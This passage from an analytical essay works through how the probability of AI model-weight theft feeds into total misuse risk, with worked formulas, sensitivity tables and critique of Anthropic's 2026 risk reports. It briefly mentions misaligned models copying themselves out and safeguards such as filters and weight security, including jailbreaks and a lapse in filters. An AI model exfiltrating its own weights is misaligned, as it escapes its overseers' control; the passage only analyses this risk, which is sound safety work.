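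However, a conditional risk leaves out how often attacks occur, which an annual risk must include. Setting P_A to 1 for every target also hides differences in how attractive the targets are. A developer that set it to 1 for both an obsolete model and its newest one might spend equally on protecting both, unless it estimated that their theft would have different consequences.

Choosing which attacker to defend against also reintroduces a judgement about likelihood or responsibility. American rules do not require nuclear plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defending against these is the state's job. RAND's security levels resemble design basis threats because each is defined by a class of attacker that the defences should stop. A developer that aims for SL3 has in effect chosen OC3 as its threat. If it leaves out foreign states,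 as the nuclear rules do, it needs to explain who will protect the weights from them, because AI developers have no equivalent arrangement with the state.

Analysts can also report a range for p, such as 1% to 20%, and carry it through to the total. This is more honest than a single figure when the evidence is weak, but analysts can still rank the options wrongly if the range ignores how thieves respond to defences.

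Developers could also report R_C and R_O separately and let readers supply p. With the same R_C and R_O as before, the total would be about 0.12% if p is 1% and 0.67% if p is 30%. This avoids any claim about what thieves will do, although R_O still depends on who the thief is. The disadvantage is that readers know less about the developer's security than the developer does.

### What Anthropic's risk reports do with theft

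Anthropic published broad risk reports in February and August 2026. Neither seems to give a probability of weight theft. They describe the risk in words and leave some attackers out of the assessment.

The clearest discussion in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* concerns known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic divides its models into two groups and argues that the weaker ones add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to people who want to misuse them. In the formula's terms, R_O is low, so p hardly matters. This deals with the objection well because it doesn't require predicting what thieves will do.

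The stronger models get extra protections called ASL-3, and here the argument does depend on p. Anthropic lists stealing the weights as one way someone might get persistent help with a weapon, and believes this would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers". It considers it "unlikely" that a thief would make an unprotected copy widely available to others. It rates the overall risk in this category as "very low but not negligible".

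A claim about the "majority of attackers" is little help in estimating p. Suppose 100 groups want to steal a model. In a given year, 95 of them each have a 0.01% chance of success, and the other five each have a 10% chance. Theft is very challenging for 95% of the attackers, but if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds that year is over 40%.

The same report excludes the attackers who are most likely to succeed. Anthropic places three groups outside the scope of ASL-3:

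- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack;
- "sophisticated insiders".

The last group, sophisticated insiders, is broader than its name suggests. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The definition doesn't mention technical skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions would qualify, although stopping insiders is part of the goal of RAND's SL3. In the earlier table of invented numbers, states accounted for seven of the ten percentage points of theft probability, and insiders accounted for some of the other three.

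These exclusions matter less than they seem to for known weapons, because that part of the report covers individuals and small groups with limited resources, and a state that steals a model has little reason to share it with them. But a state's copy could leak, and an insider might publish one. Anthropic considers wide distribution unlikely partly because theft is difficult, but its evidence for that difficulty doesn't cover states or insiders. It also expects to notice a widely available copy and act to shut it down. That could work against a public website offering the model, but not against files that people have already downloaded.

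The exclusions matter more for novel weapons, because the possible attackers include well-resourced programmes. In February Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its best model wasn't capable enough to help them much, so R_O was again low and p unimportant. It recommended that developers whose models can significantly help such attackers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also noted that it had removed some dangerous material from the training data, but that a sophisticated attacker with the weights might be able to undo the effect by training the model further.

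A separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covers only threats that come mainly from the model's own actions, which excludes theft by people. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the "blocking interventions" in its chapter on misaligned models, along with sandboxes and code reviews. Weight security there helps to lower s, the chance that a model copies itself out, as well as p.

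*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* keeps the exclusions for states and sophisticated insiders and says that no leading developer can yet defend against these attackers. Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow, because stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make it harder to get an unprotected model in other ways. Anthropic thus accepts the objection's main premise. Its own safeguards can push attackers from R_C towards theft, much as new defences at North push the thief to South.

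An analyst who held p constant would overestimate the benefit of those safeguards. If stricter checks halve R_C from 0.1% to 0.05% but raise p from 10% to 13%, and R_O stays at 2%, the total risk rises from 0.29% to about 0.30%.

Anthropic can't object in principle to giving deliberate choices a probability, because it does so elsewhere in the August report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), reports that Anthropic puts the chance that each potential attacker tries to develop a novel weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest values gives 1 in 500 per attacker per decade. Anthropic's high estimate of the total risk is 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, which would fit ten attackers.

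The criticism from thezvi closely resembles Cox's. If states believed they would often succeed, many more would try, so the first two probabilities should rise together. Better AI could raise both. Even so, readers can use the published numbers to find where they disagree and redo the calculation, which they couldn't do with a description like "very challenging".

Changes in the verbal ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising...* reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web describes a similar change for chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off for contractors. Neither change was a response to weight theft. As thezvi notes, the words don't seem to have strict definitions,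 so a reader can't tell how much p could rise before "low" became "medium".

The August report also reveals an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. Because no customers use it, R_C covers only what happens inside the company, and theft probably accounts for a larger share of misuse risk than it does for a public model. Anthropic could address this without predicting what any intelligence service will do, by assuming that a state already has a copy of Model 2 and publishing its risk rating for that case next to its current rating.

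## How much the total depends on the theft figure

A developer that hesitates to publish a theft probability can still calculate how much it affects the total risk. In the formula R = R_C + p × (R_O − R_C), the total risk R rises linearly with the theft probability p, with a slope equal to the gap between the stolen-weights risk R_O and the closed-weights risk R_C. If the gap is one percentage point, raising p from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 percentage points to the total, as does raising it from 60% to 70%.

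It also helps to know the equal-share probability, the value of p at which the stolen and closed branches contribute equally. Setting (1 − p) × R_C equal to p × R_O and solving for p gives

p = R_C / (R_C + R_O)

Most of the total comes from years with a theft if p is above this value, and from years without one if p is below it.

### Moderate and strong safeguards

The table compares two cases. The survey case uses an R_C of 0.4% and an R_O of 1.25%, two of the epidemic forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected. The strong-safeguards case uses invented figures, 0.01% and 1%, for a developer whose filters and monitoring stop almost all misuse.

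| Theft probability (p) | Survey case: total risk | Share from years with a theft | Strong-safeguards case: total risk | Share from years with a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41% | 3% | 0.020% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.49% | 26% | 0.109% | 92% |
| 25% | 0.61% | 51% | 0.258% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.83% | 76% | 0.505% | 99% |

The equal-share probability is 24% in the survey case and about 1% in the strong-safeguards case.

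Raising p from 1% to 10% adds a similar amount to both totals, 0.077 and 0.089 percentage points. In the survey case, this raises the total by about a fifth, so an analyst who can't choose between the two values of p can still say the risk is between 0.4% and 0.5%. But in the strong-safeguards case, the total rises more than fivefold, from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 900.

The better the safeguards on the service, the more the total depends on p. Filters and account bans lower R_C but do little to reduce the risk from a stolen copy, so p × R_O stays almost unchanged. If p is 10%, the developer with strong safeguards would still have a total of about 0.1% even if its safeguards on the service were perfect.

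In its February 2026 report, Anthropic treats publicly known jailbreaks as the most likely way for someone to get lasting help with a biological or chemical weapon, and lists theft among the less likely ways. It says it had found no public jailbreak that works reliably against its classifiers since upgrading them in May 2025. If that continues, theft could account for the larger part of the risk even if it became no more likely.

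However, a very low R_C needs good evidence, because it has to include the chance that the safeguards fail unnoticed. The Next Web reported one such failure, in which Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors for eleven months. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a similar failure raises the closed-weights risk to 0.5% for the year. The average R_C then rises from 0.01% to about 0.035%, and the equal-share probability rises from 1% to about 3%.

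The survey case probably exaggerates the effect of theft, because only its R_C assumes screening of DNA orders. If both branches assume screening, R_O is 0.61%, according to the earlier rough estimate. The two branches then contribute equally to the total when p is 40%, and raising p from 1% to 10% adds only 0.02 percentage points to the total.

### Subtracting the baseline

If we treat the experts' unconditional forecast of 0.3% as the baseline risk and subtract it from both branches, R_C falls to 0.1% and R_O to 0.95%. The equal-share probability drops from 24% to about 9.5%.

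The gap between the branches is still 0.85 points, so a theft adds as much risk as before, but the total is smaller without the baseline. Moving p from 1% to 10% now raises the total from 0.109% to 0.185%, an increase of 71% instead of 19%. At a p of 10%, years with a theft account for 26% of the risk from all human-caused epidemics, which includes the baseline, and 51% of the risk that AI adds. Anyone quoting such a share should say which risk they mean.

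Developers disagree about what to subtract. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they measure added risk against different baselines, including human performance. If a developer included the help available from existing AI models in the baseline and put it at 0.35%, the equal-share probability in the survey case would fall to about 5%.

### The largest theft probability a limit allows

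If a developer or regulator sets a limit L on the total risk, the formula gives the largest p that keeps the total within it:

largest p = (L − R_C) / (R_O − R_C)

In the survey case with a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.1 divided by 0.85, or about 12%. If R_C is above the limit, no amount of security can bring the total below it. If R_O is below the limit, the total stays below it even if theft is certain.

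This calculation can be more useful than an estimate of p, because it is easier to judge whether the probability of theft is below 12% than to estimate it. But when R_C is close to the limit, small errors in R_C greatly change the largest tolerable p. If R_C were 0.35% instead of 0.4%, the largest tolerable p would be 17%, and if R_C were 0.45%, it would be about 6%. With DNA screening in both branches, the largest tolerable p would be almost 50%.

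The limit and the risk estimates must also either both include the baseline or both exclude it. A limit of 0.5% including the baseline is the same as a limit of 0.2% on added risk, and both give 12%. Subtracting the baseline from the estimates but keeping the limit at 0.5% would wrongly give 47%. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the existing risk before comparing the result with the developer's threshold. In their example, the developer does not deploy an assistant whose estimated risk is above that threshold.

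Other industries have numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such event in 114,155 years of continuous flight. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

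Copying these numbers would be a mistake, because a limit for catastrophes has to account for how many people would die together. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000 worldwide, so a 0.5% annual chance of one gives the average person a 1 in 16 million chance of dying in it each year. That is far below the British "broadly acceptable" level, but few people would accept a 1 in 200 chance of such an epidemic every year.

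AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. These thresholds don't include a probability of harm, so an analyst can't use them to calculate the largest tolerable p. Anthropic's recommended standard for the industry does cover both branches of the formula. It requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". If the standard defined "significantly" with a number, it would imply a largest tolerable p.

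### Averages and spreads

So far each case has used a single value of p, but an analyst will usually have a range. If p is independent of R_C and R_O, only its average affects the expected total:

expected R = (1 − average p) × average R_C + average p × average R_O

The spread of p still affects the chance that the total exceeds a limit. The next table uses the survey case and three sets of beliefs about p, each with an average of 10%.

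| Belief about p | Expected total | Chance that the total is above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 10% | 0.485% | 0% |
| 5% or 15%, equally likely | 0.485% | 50% |
| 5% with a chance of nine in ten, 55% with a chance of one in ten | 0.485% | 10% |

A developer that cares only about expected harm should treat all three alike. A regulator might instead require 90% confidence that the total is below 0.5%. The developer would fail this test if p were equally likely to be 5% or 15%, even though the total would be at most 0.53%. It would barely pass with the beliefs in the last row, which leave a one in ten chance that the total is 0.87%. A regulator that sets a confidence requirement therefore also needs to limit how high the total may be in the remaining cases.

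The average of p is enough only for the period that p covers. If p is known to be 10% every year, the chance of theft over five years is 41%. With the beliefs in the last row, it is about 30%, because a developer with a p of 55% will almost certainly lose its weights early, and only the first theft counts. If p and R_O tend to be high together, as they may be when models become more capable, the expected total is higher than the formula gives with averages.

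### Finding the input that matters most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. The simplest method varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The results below are for the strong-safeguards case, where the central p is 10% and the central total is 0.109%.

| Input | Low value | High value | Total with low value | Total with high value |
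|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2% | 18% | 0.030% | 0.188% |
| R_O | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.029% | 0.189% |
| R_C | 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.105% | 0.114% |

An analyst with these ranges can almost ignore the uncertainty about R_C and should focus on refining p and R_O. In the survey case, R_C matters more than p or R_O. Raising or lowering R_C by half moves that total to about 0.67% or 0.31%, while the same changes to p move it only to 0.55% or 0.42%.

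Varying one input at a time doesn't show how large the total gets when several are high together. No total in the table is above 0.19%, but if p is 18% and R_O is 1.8%, the total is 0.33%. Righetti found the same problem in the model of epidemics started by individuals, where the baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Raising the share of science graduates who could make a virus to 10% gives fewer than 10,000 expected deaths. Raising the rate at which they attempt an attack to one per million gives fewer than 33,000, but making both changes gives more than 100,000.

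A simulation avoids this because it draws all the inputs at random, and the analyst can measure how much of the total's variance (a measure of spread) comes from each. If each input in the table is equally likely to take its low or high value, independently of the others, p alone accounts for 37% of the variance and R_O alone for 38%. Another 24% comes from the two in combination, and R_C accounts for about 0.1%. These shares depend on the ranges, so an analyst who is overconfident about an input and gives it too narrow a range will also underrate its importance.

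*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* measures how much each input adds to the uncertainty in its nine models of cyberattacks. For each model, it compares the full range of simulated results with the range that remains when one input is known. The number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage all contributed similar amounts of uncertainty.

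Those inputs don't include theft. The study forecasts more successful attacks as AI improves, but only "assuming that attackers can gain access to such AI". For a closed model with strong safeguards, whether they can depends largely on p. Adding theft as a fifth input would show whether it matters more than the other four.

### Lowering p or lowering R_C

A developer with money for only one improvement can compare how much each option would reduce the total. The figures below give those reductions in percentage points, starting from a p of 10%.

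| Improvement | Survey case | Survey case without the baseline | Strong-safeguards case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve p | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| Halve R_C | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| Halve R_O | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

No safeguard on an AI service could achieve the 0.180 in the survey case. That figure assumes R_C falls from 0.4% to 0.2%, which is below the 0.3% baseline for epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. The column without the baseline is a fairer guide, and in that column the three improvements have about the same effect. With strong safeguards, halving p has eleven times the effect of halving R_C.

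Halving p lowers the total more than halving R_C does whenever p is greater than R_C / R_O. That threshold is 10.5% in the survey case without the baseline and 1% in the strong-safeguards case.

Costs can change whether security or better filters are the better choice. Suppose halving p costs $100 million in security work and halving R_C costs $20 million in better filters. In the survey case without the baseline, the filters reduce the total about five times as much per dollar as security does, but in the strong-safeguards case, security still reduces it about twice as much per dollar as the filters do.

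Filters also have drawbacks that don't appear in a developer's budget. Anthropic warns, in a discussion of new kinds of weapons, that blocking every relevant use of its models could seriously slow beneficial research in the life sciences. A developer in the strong-safeguards case would burden its customers in this way for a reduction of less than 0.005 points. Better security also has drawbacks, such as slowing down the developer's staff, but customers would hardly notice most of it.

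Stricter filters are also worth less than the table suggests if they push attackers towards theft.

### When more research on p could change a decision

Research on p can change a release decision only if it might move the estimate across the largest tolerable value. In the survey case with a limit of 0.5%, that value is 12%. If a developer is confident that p is between 2% and 8%, a better estimate won't change what it should do.

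In the earlier example, having outside teams test the developer's defences could change the release decision. The analyst started with a p of 12.5%, which gives a total of 0.506%, just above the limit. If 20 teams tried and all failed, p would fall to 7.7% and the total to 0.465%, so the developer could release the model. If at least one team succeeded, p would rise to 14.9% and the total to 0.527%.

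An input can account for most of the total risk without affecting the decision. If the probability of theft, p, is 10%, theft accounts for 92% of the risk in the strong-safeguards case. But with a limit of 0.5% on total risk, the largest tolerable p is almost 50%, and few analysts would expect research to raise their estimate that far. With a limit of 0.05%, the largest tolerable p would be 4%, and the decision would depend almost entirely on security.

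We can also estimate the value of the research. Suppose the benefits of release balance the risk at the 0.5% limit, and the alternative is to keep the weights offline, where nobody can steal or misuse them. In the survey case, if p is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the expected total is 0.485% and the developer should release the model. If research showed that p was 15%, the total would be 0.5275% and the developer would keep the weights offline, avoiding a net loss equal to 0.0275 percentage points of risk. There is a 50% chance of this result, so the research is worth about 0.014 percentage points on average. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, that is equivalent to about 14 expected deaths a year.

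If there is a 90% chance that p is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 55%, the same research is worth about 37 expected deaths. The total is then much less likely to exceed the limit, but when it does, it exceeds it by much more. Real research would leave some doubt about p, so it would be worth less than these figures.

The assumption about keeping the weights offline matters because a developer that cancels a release but leaves the model on its ordinary servers can still lose it to a thief. In the strong-safeguards case with a p of 10%, cancelling the release without changing p would remove at most 0.009 of the 0.109 percentage points of risk. Release probably raises p, though, because it puts copies on more machines and connects them to customers. If p were 6% for internal use and 10% after release, and internal use were otherwise harmless, release would raise the total from 0.06% to 0.109%.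 A developer deciding on release therefore needs to know how much release would change p. The overall level of p matters more for the earlier decision whether to train the model.

Murray and colleagues recommend directing research at the inputs whose uncertainty most affects the upper end of the risk estimate. They expect these to be quantities with no fixed maximum, such as the number of attempts, more often than probabilities. This seems likely for theft too. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, going from one attempt a year to 20 raises p from 5% to 64%. Developers can run more red-team tests to narrow their estimate of the success rate, but they would probably need help from intelligence agencies to narrow their estimate of the number of attempts.
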